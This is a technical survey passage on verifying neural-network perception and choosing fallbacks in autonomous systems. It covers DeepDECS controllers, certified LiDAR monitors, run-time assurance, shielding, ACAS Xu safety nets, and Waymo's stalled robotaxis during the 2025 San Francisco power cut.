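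Both percentages depend on how common collision courses are. Collision courses make up 11.5% of the test inputs, but the robot's model assumes 25% whenever another object is nearby. At 25%, the same network would be wrong in 1.8% of passed cases and 9.6% of failed ones. DeepDECS allows for this difference because its probabilities are conditional on the true class.

To see what the check is worth, suppose another object is nearby 80% of the time, as in the model, and each wait lasts 5 seconds and leads to a fresh situation. The counts above then give these results for four simple controllers:

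| Controller | Chance of a collision | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Never wait | 20% | 0 seconds |
| Wait if the network says "collision course" | 2.8% | 2.3 seconds |
| Also wait if it says "no collision course" but the check fails | 1.2% | 4.0 seconds |
| Ignore the check, and wait at random after 83% of "no collision course" answers | 1.2% | 12.6 seconds |

The last two controllers are equally safe, but the one that uses the check has about a third of the other's delay. In practice the benefit may be smaller, because a slow object could stay on the same course while the robot waits, and the network could repeat its mistake.

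Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. The actual collision rates and journey times of these controllers usually differed from the predicted ones.

### Estimating the driver's attention

Some cars can drive themselves in limited conditions but need a person who can take over on request. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) describes a 2020 UN regulation for cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 60 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must stop, possibly in a motorway lane. Timely alerts could make such stops rarer.

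The DeepDECS driver study used a network that classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. Its inputs include eye movements, heart rate, sweating, other activities such as using a phone, and data from the car. All the data came from people in a driving simulator and was split into 60% for training, 15% for calibration and validation, and 25% for testing.

The controller can use a light, a sound, a vibration or any combination of them. Over a 45-minute drive, the expected total risk had to stay below 100 and the expected total nuisance below 6,000, on scales defined for the model. The goal of the search was to make both as low as possible within those limits.

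Two checks and three classes give 12 combinations of answer and check results, and the controller can use any of eight alert settings for each. That makes 8¹², or about 69 billion, possible controllers. Calinescu and colleagues therefore used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates found so far. Each search examined up to 200,000 candidates, so it may have missed the best ones.

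They compared the 0.8 confidence threshold with a local robustness certificate from a GloRo net, for a distance of 0.05. Either check led to better controllers than no check, but the confidence threshold did much better than the certificate. Using both was only slightly better than the threshold alone. In the robot example, though, the certificate did slightly better than the threshold.

The threshold took as little as 0.2 milliseconds per prediction, while running both checks took up to 110.2 milliseconds. That is fast enough for driver monitoring, since the regulation allows 30 seconds to establish that a driver is unavailable. The steering networks in the fog study make a decision every 200 milliseconds, so running both checks could use more than half of that time.

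These results come from a model, and nobody has reported how drivers respond to the finished alert system. The model also requires the rate at which attention changes under each alert, which the 2021 paper describes as much harder to determine than the controller's timing. The test data came from the same simulator study as the training data, so they are weak evidence about other drivers on real roads.

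### What the certificate's soundness adds

The confidence threshold did better than the GloRo certificate, even though only the certificate is sound. The certificate shows only that the network's answer is stable, but the controller relies on the network being right about the driver.

DeepDECS also designs its controller without using the soundness of its checks. It measures how well each check separates right answers from wrong ones, so an unsound check with the same confusion matrices would lead to the same controller and the same predicted risk.

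Soundness matters more when someone may be tampering with the inputs. An attacker might find a small input change that makes the network give a wrong answer with confidence above 0.8, and matrices built from ordinary data would not reveal this. A certificate guarantees that no change within the stated distance altered the answer. The driver study measured performance on ordinary data, so its ranking does not reflect this protection.

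The study used only one threshold and one distance, and the ranking might also change with others. A certificate for a different distance could be a better or worse guide to accuracy, as it was for the digit classifiers in the previous section.

The 2021 paper outlined plans for a fixed rule that would lower the driver's attention rating whenever a reading fell outside the regions a verifier had found robust. DeepDECS improves on this by measuring how much caution is needed when a check fails. If the network is nearly as accurate on uncertified readings, the controller doesn't need to give the driver extra alerts.

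### Why an extra check cannot hurt, in theory

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse. Any controller designed for the existing checks can still be used, because it can ignore the new check's verdicts, for instance if they are random. Even a check that is always wrong would help, since the controller could trust the network whenever the check failed.

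The theorem assumes that the test data represent the operating conditions and that the measured probabilities are correct. With limited data, an extra check can do harm, because each new check doubles the number of groups and some become small. DeepDECS, like the TaxiNet model, treats any error missing from the test data as impossible. If a group contains only 30 inattentive drivers, all classified correctly, the true error rate could still be about 10%, and the resulting controller might withhold an alert that the driver needs.

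Probability ranges like those of Cleaveland and colleagues would make the design more cautious. Engineers could also test the chosen controller on data not used to design it.

Conditions can also change after release. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) extends DeepDECS to such changes by measuring the errors of an updated network and designing a new controller while the system is operating. Measuring these errors still requires inputs with known true classes, which may be scarce just after conditions change.

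### Physical evidence that the lane is clear

A confusion matrix shows how reliable an "all clear" is on average, but not whether the lane is clear now. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) propose that the perception system justify each decision to a small, trusted monitor. They call the evidence a certificate, but it is a set of sensor readings, not a verifier's proof about a network.

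Their main example uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Each reflection shows that nothing blocked the beam before that point. The perception software selects a set of reflections and sends them to the monitor along with the proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed. The monitor then applies three tests:

- **Distance:** every point is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
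- **Spread:** the points cover the full width and height of the lane.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are below a set limit.

Suppose the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres, and an object 30 centimetres wide and tall stands within the stopping distance. It must block at least one of the beams needed to cover the lane. If the software includes that reading, the distance test fails. If it omits the reading, the gap is too wide and the density test fails.

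This division of work is useful in snow. A conventional monitor would have to filter out reflections from snowflakes itself. If it ignored close reflections whenever they made up less than 10% of the total, it could miss a motorcycle, but if it reacted to all of them, it would brake for snow. Filtering snow well requires software that is hard to verify. In Certified Control, the perception software does the filtering, and the monitor only checks whether the remaining points cover the lane.

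The sensor is also meant to sign its readings cryptographically, so that faulty or malicious software can select readings but not invent them. The LiDAR experiments did not include this step. In a separate timing test, signing and verifying 100 points with a shared secret took 1.4 milliseconds.

### What the proofs cover

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's 32 lines of code carry out the specified tests. They also used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check that the argument about gaps holds for rows of 3 to 99 points. The perception software has 2,162 lines, including 2,064 in general-purpose libraries, and none of it has to be correct for the monitor's tests to be valid.

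The published argument that passing these tests implies safety contains a small error. Suppose the rows of points may be 30 centimetres apart and each point may be 5 centimetres above or below its row's stated height. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no object taller than 35 centimetres can be present. But the points in the upper row could all be 5 centimetres too high and those in the lower row 5 centimetres too low, leaving a 40-centimetre gap. Z3 checked only points along a single line, so it could not reveal the error. Adding the permitted deviation twice corrects it.

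The size of object that the monitor can rule out also depends on distance. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the work by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives an example setting that rules out objects at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance it could rule out a car but not a motorcycle. By the same ratio, it could rule out a person half a metre wide only within about 53 metres. A smaller permitted gap between readings would let the monitor rule out smaller objects, if the sensor produces enough readings to meet it.

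The tests cannot rule out a tall, thin pole, or a horizontal barrier that lies between two rows of readings. They also check each moment separately, so a lane can pass them while a cyclist is about to enter it. The safety argument still relies on the sensor, the brakes and a correct estimate of where the lane is.

Jackson and colleagues tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car. The monitor let the car continue through confetti representing snow. When they made the perception software wrongly filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the evidence. These trials show that the idea can work, but they don't measure how often it fails.

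### False alarms and lane markings

The monitor can also reject a safe action, because a paper bag leaves the same hole in the readings as a rock of the same size. A bug in the perception software can cause a false alarm if it makes the software select too few points on an empty road.

Jackson and colleagues had more false alarms with a second monitor, which checks lane markings in camera images. The perception software supplies the image and the lines it has found. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart and match bright edges in the image. It rejected a correct line because the paint had faded, and it also failed when queuing cars hid the markings.

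On recordings from real drives, this monitor caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system. Openpilot corrected each error within a few seconds. Each check by the monitor took about 0.18 seconds. But the study reports no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how often a car with this monitor would brake for no reason. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining evidence from several frames, which could help when another vehicle briefly hides a line.

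Sunlight reflected from a concrete barrier, among other things, can look like a painted line to a camera. A third monitor therefore also requires LiDAR points showing that the line lies on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the pair. However, it relies on the perception software to calculate where the ground is, so engineers have to trust that calculation too.

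### Railway signs

*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) adapts the idea to signs in a railway yard. A neural network finds a sign and sends the monitor the image, the sign's position and its class. The monitor crops the image and looks for two shapes of similar size at the angle expected for that class, which is 0 degrees for a "stop" sign and 45 degrees for a "track free" sign.

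They tested three versions of the YOLOv8 object detector on 45,472 generated images containing 74,935 signs.

| Detector | False detections without the monitor | False detections with it | Correct detections without it | Correct detections with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| Small | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| Medium | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The monitor removed nearly all the false detections, but with the nano detector it also rejected 7,661 correct ones, or 19%. Roßbach and Leuschel report that the nano detector still finds 66% of signs with the monitor, but their calculation leaves out the signs that the monitor rejected. With those signs included, the figure from the raw counts is 44%, compared with 54% without the monitor.

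Rejecting a correct "track free" sign delays the train, but rejecting a correct "stop" sign could cause a collision. The monitor therefore needs a rule for rejected detections, such as treating every one as a possible stop sign. The monitor also can't help when the network misses a sign altogether, so Roßbach and Leuschel suggest using a map of expected signs and stopping the train if one isn't detected.

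The number of false detections may not be as low on a real railway. The researchers made the test images by altering a few sign pictures and pasting them onto video frames, so the 10,135 false detections from the medium version are far from independent. They also have not yet verified the monitor or the image-processing library it uses. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) connected this kind of monitor to a YOLO detector and a formal model of the train's steering system.

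### Certifying object detectors

Verifying the detector itself could show that small changes to an image don't make it miss an object. This is harder than verifying a classifier. As *LipSSD* (2026) explains, a detector produces a variable number of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score, and then discards low-confidence and duplicate boxes. A proof about the final output has to cover all these steps.

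A verifier also needs a measure of how closely a predicted box matches the correct one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the correct box is 10 by 10 pixels and the verifier shows that each edge of the predicted box is within 1 pixel of the correct one. In the worst case the predicted box is 8 by 8, so the IoU is 64/100 = 0.64. If the requirement is an IoU of at least 0.5, the verifier has proved that the predicted box meets it.

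Plain interval arithmetic would leave this case undecided. It bounds the shared area and the total area separately, as if the smallest shared area of 64 could occur together with a total area of 180, which gives a lower limit on IoU of only 0.36. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents an interval method designed for IoU and reports that it is more accurate than a plain version. The paper tests the method on handwritten digits and on finding a runway from an approaching aircraft.

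*LipSSD* also describes a 2025 study by Nirala and Sarkar, who used interval bounds to train and certify a modified YOLO runway detector on image crops of 128 by 128 pixels. *LipSSD* concludes that such methods don't yet work for large detectors and datasets.

The object detector in the 2026 verification competition was smaller still. The property Ladner and colleagues describe covers the network's raw output of 845 candidate boxes, but not the later removal of duplicates. It also doesn't rule out boxes around objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

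Requiring more precise positions makes proofs harder to obtain. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) studies networks that locate particular points on an object when something covers part of the image. At the loosest error limit, the verifier proved 199 of 200 cases, and tests found no failures in any of them. At the tightest limit, tests found no failures in 86 of 97 cases, but the verifier proved only 10. The paper attributes the difference to the verifier's loose bounds.

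Smoothing can provide statistical guarantees for larger detectors. One version, median smoothing, runs the detector on about 2,000 noisy copies of an image for each detection and uses the median box positions. The nano detector in the railway study takes 2 milliseconds per run, so one smoothed detection would take 4 seconds if the runs happened one after another.

*LipSSD* limits how strongly parts of a detector can respond to changes in the image. On road scenes, one attack cut an ordinary detector's accuracy score from 78.7 to 35.1, but the modified detector's only from 74.7 to 69.0. On runway images, an attack on the box positions cut the ordinary detector's score from 96.5 to 2.2 and the modified detector's from 88.8 to 37.4. The modified detector is harder to fool with these attacks, but its robustness isn't certified, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

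## What should the system do when it still cannot certify a decision?

When a check fails and there is no time for a better one, the system can either act on the uncertified decision or use a fallback. Let p be the chance that the uncertified decision causes harm, H the size of that harm and F the full cost of the fallback. Acting on the decision costs p × H on average, so the system should use the fallback when

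p × H > F.

This is the same as p > F/H. For example, the robot from the previous section can wait or go when another object is nearby. When its network reports "no collision course", the report is wrong in 0.7% of cases if the confidence check passes and in 4.0% if it fails. If a collision is 50 times as bad as a wait, F/H is 2%, so the robot should go when the check passes and wait when it fails.

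F must include the fallback's own dangers. If the robot waits in a busy aisle and something hits it just as hard 3% of the time, F/H rises to 5%. The robot should then go even when the check fails, because the 4.0% risk is below 5%. For a car, F changes from moment to moment. Braking hard adds little to F on an empty street and much more with a lorry close behind.

The estimate of p needs the same care. The rates of 0.7% and 4.0% come from test data in which 11.5% of situations were collision courses. If 25% were collision courses, as the robot's model assumes, the rates would be 1.8% and 9.6%. The decisions would stay the same, but 1.8% is just below the threshold. Small samples also limit what engineers can conclude about p. If they have seen 100 uncertified decisions of some kind and none caused harm, the 3/n rule shows only that p is below about 3%. They would need about 150 such decisions,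 all harmless, to show that it is below 2%.

### When nobody knows the odds

Sometimes nobody can estimate p, because the situation is new or an attacker may have chosen the input. A cautious designer can then choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This worst-case rule in effect sets p to 1, so the system uses the fallback whenever F is less than H.

Always using the fallback can lead to a higher expected loss than always going ahead. If p is really 0.7% and F/H is 2%, the loss is almost three times as high. The rule can also make a system unusable. A car that makes five decisions a second and fails to certify 1% of them would use its fallback every 20 seconds on average. An attacker who can make certification fail could stop the car at will.

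The rule doesn't help if the fallback's worst outcome is just as bad, for example if the car would have to stop on a level crossing. If engineers can put an upper limit on p, they can use that limit in the cost rule instead of 1.

### Reading the sensor again

The easiest fallback is to take another reading. In the taxiing model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, 17.9% of images fail the run-time check, and the system stops after a set number of consecutive failures. They suggest it could instead slow down or alert an operator, since repeated failures may indicate bad weather or a broken sensor.

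Suppose the limit is ten failures in a row. If the readings were independent, the probability of reaching it would be only about 3 in 100 million, but fog affects every image. If one journey in 100 takes place in fog so thick that every image fails, the probability is at least 1%, about 300,000 times as high.

Repeated readings can also let a wrong answer through. Suppose the network is wrong on every image in some fog, and the check catches 80% of these errors. With one reading, a wrong answer passes 20% of the time. If the system takes up to ten readings and stops at the first one that passes, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Engineers can reduce this risk by requiring several passes in a row, although that won't help if the check misses the error on every frame. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, is more useful because fog affects it less.

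### Choosing an action that is safe either way

When a verifier cannot certify a decision, it can usually still rule out some of the classifier's possible answers. If only two remain, the system can look for an action that is safe under both.

Suppose the aircraft in the three-position taxiing model described earlier is pointing straight, but the system can't tell whether it is left of the line, on it or right of it. Turning left is dangerous if the aircraft is on the left, and turning right is dangerous if it is on the right, but going straight is safe in all three positions. Going straight gives the system more time, but it will never bring the aircraft back to the line.

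Sometimes no such action exists. If the aircraft might be on the left pointing left or on the right pointing right, the controller needs to turn right in one case and left in the other. The verifier's list also includes only the answers that the network might give to similar inputs, so if the network is consistently wrong about a scene, the true answer may not be on the list.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

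A system can also hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot lost consciousness during a tight turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

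In run-time assurance, a monitor watches the state of the system and switches from the main controller to a backup when necessary. The main controller can be a person or a neural network. The safety proof doesn't depend on its inner workings, so engineers don't need to redo the proof each time they retrain the network.

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still keep the system safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 mph has not yet crashed, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but no controller can save it. For a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is

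20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

Waiting until the wall is 25 metres away would be too late, because the car could travel 8 metres before it starts to slow if the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds and the brakes take up to another 0.2 seconds to respond. The monitor must therefore switch at the first check that finds the wall less than 33 metres away.

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a general rule for robots. It uses the Simplex architecture, in which a decision module chooses between an advanced controller and a safe controller. Every Δ seconds, the decision module checks whether any possible command could take the robot out of its safe region within 2Δ. If so, it switches to the safe controller. The look-ahead is 2Δ because the next check is up to Δ away and the safe controller may need another Δ to start.

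They prove that the robot never leaves the safe region if it starts in a suitable state and these conditions hold:

- Both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds.
- The safe controller, once in charge, keeps the robot in the safe region.
- The decision module returns control only in a smaller region, from which no command could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.

Returning control to the advanced controller matters for performance. A drone flew a test route in 10 seconds with the advanced controller alone, but it could hit obstacles. The route took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with SOTER switching between the two.

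Desai and colleagues then simulated 104 hours of flight. The safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, and the advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. But the drone crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller in time. These delays violated the proof's timing condition, so the crashes don't contradict the proof. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent them.

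The proof also assumes that the drone knows its own position and that the obstacles are fixed and already mapped, so it doesn't cover uncertified decisions that come from perception. A backup controller that relies on the same camera may fail at the same time as the main one.

### Keeping a plan that needs no camera

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, deal with failed perception by making sure in advance that the system can do without it. They use model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At each step, their controller makes two plans:

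1. The normal plan uses the network's estimates to pursue the task.
2. The fallback plan uses only measurements that don't depend on the network, such as speed. It must end in a state where the system can stay safe without perception, such as a stopped aircraft or a landed drone.

Both plans must begin with the same action, so the system can take that action and still have a complete fallback plan if perception fails immediately afterwards. If no fallback plan exists for a risky action, the controller doesn't take it.

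In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road. Landing was its fallback, but landing on the road was unsafe. The drone slowed down before the road and crossed only when it had found a plan for landing on the far side. Another controller looked for a landing plan only after the drone's vision failed, and the drone came down on the road.

The guarantee requires a monitor that detects when perception becomes unreliable. Sinha and colleagues tested one on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. They trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it in rain, snow and darkness. They counted the network as unreliable once its error exceeded 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

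To set the monitor's alarm level, they recorded 100 runs and noted the monitor's score at the first moment in each run when the error was too large. Taking one moment per run avoids treating successive frames as independent. If m of the runs contain such a fault, the chance that the monitor misses a fault in a new run is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1),

where δ is a tolerance that the engineers choose. With a total limit of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in the tests. When the monitor stopped the aircraft, it would otherwise have left the runway more than 80% of the time, so fewer than 20% of the stops were unnecessary.

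A limit of 10% is useful for comparing designs but far too high for real aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation requirement that the most serious failures occur less than once per billion flight hours. Lowering the limit to even 0.1% would require more than 999 recorded runs with faults; otherwise, the monitor would have to raise the alarm every time. The limit applies only if the new conditions resemble the recorded ones. The method also does not let the aircraft resume normal operation after a false alarm.

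### Acting freely only in regions checked in advance

A shield is a program that checks each action a controller proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Checking every action takes time, and the replacement may be bad for the task. Verification-guided shielding reduces both problems. Before release, a tool identifies the input regions where the controller appears safe. The controller acts without checks in those regions, and the shield runs only outside them.

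In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) apply this to robots controlled by large pretrained models, which are far too big to verify. They split the controller in two. The large model interprets the camera image and the instructions, and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 neurons. The small network also receives simple safety readings, such as 11 LiDAR distances, and chooses the action.

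Only the small network needs checking. The tool looks for regions where the small network's action is safe for every list of numbers the large model could send, so a mistake by the large model should not make the robot unsafe in those regions. In simulation, the robots broke no safety rules with the shield on.

| Task | Inputs in regions labelled safe | Actions replaced | Success rate without shield | Success rate with shield | Violations without shield |
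|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the drops in performance as small, which is fair for three of the tasks. But with the off-the-shelf model, the success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced barely 1% of actions. An episode can last 500 steps, so 1% can mean about five actions, and changing a few actions at critical moments can make the episode fail.

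They also ran 18 trials with a real indoor robot. It reached its goal in 61.1% of trials both with and without the shield. It collided in 27.8% of trials without the shield and in none with it. This is encouraging, but after 18 trials the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as 15%.

The regions are not certified in the sense used here, because the tool is a version of ε-ProVe, which tests random points in each region. It used 3,500 points per region in simulation but 100 for the real robot. Corsi and colleagues give 97.6% confidence that at most 0.5% of the labelled space is unsafe. That confidence is hard to reconcile with 100 points per region, because a region that is 0.5% unsafe would pass all 100 tests about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰).

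The method also works only for rules that simple sensors can check. LiDAR can show that a wall is close, but not that a glass is too near the edge of a table.

### Looking up the answer instead

For aircraft collision avoidance, the best fallback may be to look up a stored answer. The designers of ACAS X, the next generation of collision-avoidance systems, calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The full table takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even a heavily reduced version for the horizontal manoeuvres of ACAS Xu exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space.

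The networks do not reproduce it perfectly. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that closed-loop verification found unsafe behaviour in one compressed version. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe a design that keeps the network but corrects it with part of the original table. The earlier version works as follows:

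1. Divide the possible situations into boxes.
2. For each box, ask a verifier whether the network's advice always agrees with the table.
3. If the verifier can't confirm this, store the table's advice for that box.
4. In flight, check the stored boxes first, and use the network only if the situation is in none of them.

The only harm from a timeout or a loose bound is therefore slightly higher memory use. In one study of 304,000 boxes, the network agreed with the table in about 95% of cases, and the stored entries took up at most 162 kilobytes.

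Christensen and colleagues instead compare the network with the table at every point on a grid and store the points where the two differ. Their networks match the table on at least 97% of the points. The network and stored points together are almost 1,000 times smaller than the table for horizontal advice and more than 10 times smaller for vertical advice. This system always gives the table's answer at the grid points, but the comparison doesn't cover situations between them. The older method has a stronger guarantee because it covers whole boxes.

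This fallback causes no delay or abstentions, but it needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody can make for camera images. The table's advice must also be good, since the method only makes the network match the table. The tables in these tests are simplified, and those for the full systems are up to 10,000 times larger.

### Slowing down or stopping

A car has no such table, so its usual fallback is to slow down. This works well because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 10 metres from half that speed. Slowing down also gives the car more time to take new readings before it reaches a possible obstacle.

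A car that brakes for no reason endangers the vehicles behind it. In February 2022, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking while drivers were using driver-assistance features. Drivers who often experience this may also switch the system off and lose its protection in real emergencies. Similarly, Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II, the current collision-avoidance system for aircraft, often alerts pilots when there is no danger, which adds to their workload.

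A stopped car can also be unsafe, because it may be in a live traffic lane, in the path of an ambulance or in rising water.

### Asking a person

Remote help lets a driverless car use human judgement without a person on board. It failed on a large scale on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But a car may also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for the reply.

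Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, states that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests caused a backlog and added to congestion. It does not give the number of cars that stopped. At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), he declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets.

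Three weeks later, in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), Waymo (2026) gave the figures:

- Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area.
- They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help.
- More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the others.
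- Emergency workers moved two cars themselves.

Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the figure overstates the effect of the dark signals. But the filing omits how many of the stops blocked traffic and how long they lasted.

This kind of fallback can fail suddenly. Some signals were dark from noon, but the cars had no notable problems for about five hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

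Suppose a team can answer 60 requests a minute. If cars make 50 requests a minute, each gets a quick reply. If they make 80, the queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute, and each waiting car may block others that then need help too. The cost of the fallback, F, therefore depends on how many cars are using it at once. An engineer who measures F on a normal day will greatly underestimate it for a power cut, because a power cut affects many cars at once, just as fog affects all ten readings taken in it.

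Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, called the episode an apparent "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. More staff might not have been enough. A commentary from Stanford CIS, an internet law and policy centre, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers may need to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if each helper sees only one car. Remote help also needs a working connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut knocked out mobile networks too.

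Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, which lets its cars cross dark signals there with fewer requests for help. These changes address dark signals, but other events can still affect many cars at once:

- On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports.
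- In November 2026, several of its cars caused traffic jams in the same city because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo paused the service, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

Pausing the service is a fallback for the whole fleet that keeps more cars from getting stuck. It works best if the company acts before the cars need help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars in 15 US cities that keep meeting situations they have no scripted response for, so alerts for known problems will not be enough.

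### Rules on handover and stopping

If the car has a driver, the system can ask the driver to take over. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, sets rules for this in cars that keep their lane by themselves. It originally applied at up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system can't continue, it must ask the driver to take over and keep driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request, unless there is a severe fault, before it starts to stop the car. It then turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

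At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds and then needs another 160 metres to stop at that rate. The system must therefore keep the car safe for about half a kilometre after requesting a handover. A handover is suitable when the car is approaching the end of its operating conditions, such as a motorway exit or a change in the weather. It takes too long to help with an uncertified decision about an object 100 metres ahead. The regulation requires the car itself to deal with an imminent collision.

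Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so the rules cover how they stop and what the company does next. California long had little data on this. The CPUC noted in an earlier proceeding that its programmes did not require detailed reports on stops without a collision. A 2024 decision then defined the two-minute "stoppage event" that Waymo counted in its filing. Under AB 1777, a state law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

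At the request of CPUC staff, Waymo supplied more information in May 2026 about rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). In its January filing, the company had argued that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue that called for new rules.

### Going ahead and recording the risk

Sometimes every fallback is worse than the risk of acting on the uncertified decision, and the system should then act on it. An aircraft about to touch down can't stop in the air, and a car halfway across a junction should usually clear it. The system should save the input, the result of the check, the estimated risk and what happened next. Engineers can label these cases later and use them to improve the estimate of p. This works only if someone reviews the records, because a run of good luck can otherwise make a risky decision look safe.

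Waymo moved in this direction after the power cut, and its cars now cross dark signals with fewer requests for confirmation. Whether this is right depends on how often a car makes a dangerous mistake at a dark signal without help. If all 7,000 crossings were independent and free of dangerous mistakes, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about one in 2,300. But a remote worker had confirmed some of these crossings, so they are weaker evidence about cars that decide alone. Waymo could get a better estimate by counting how often its remote workers told a car not to go.
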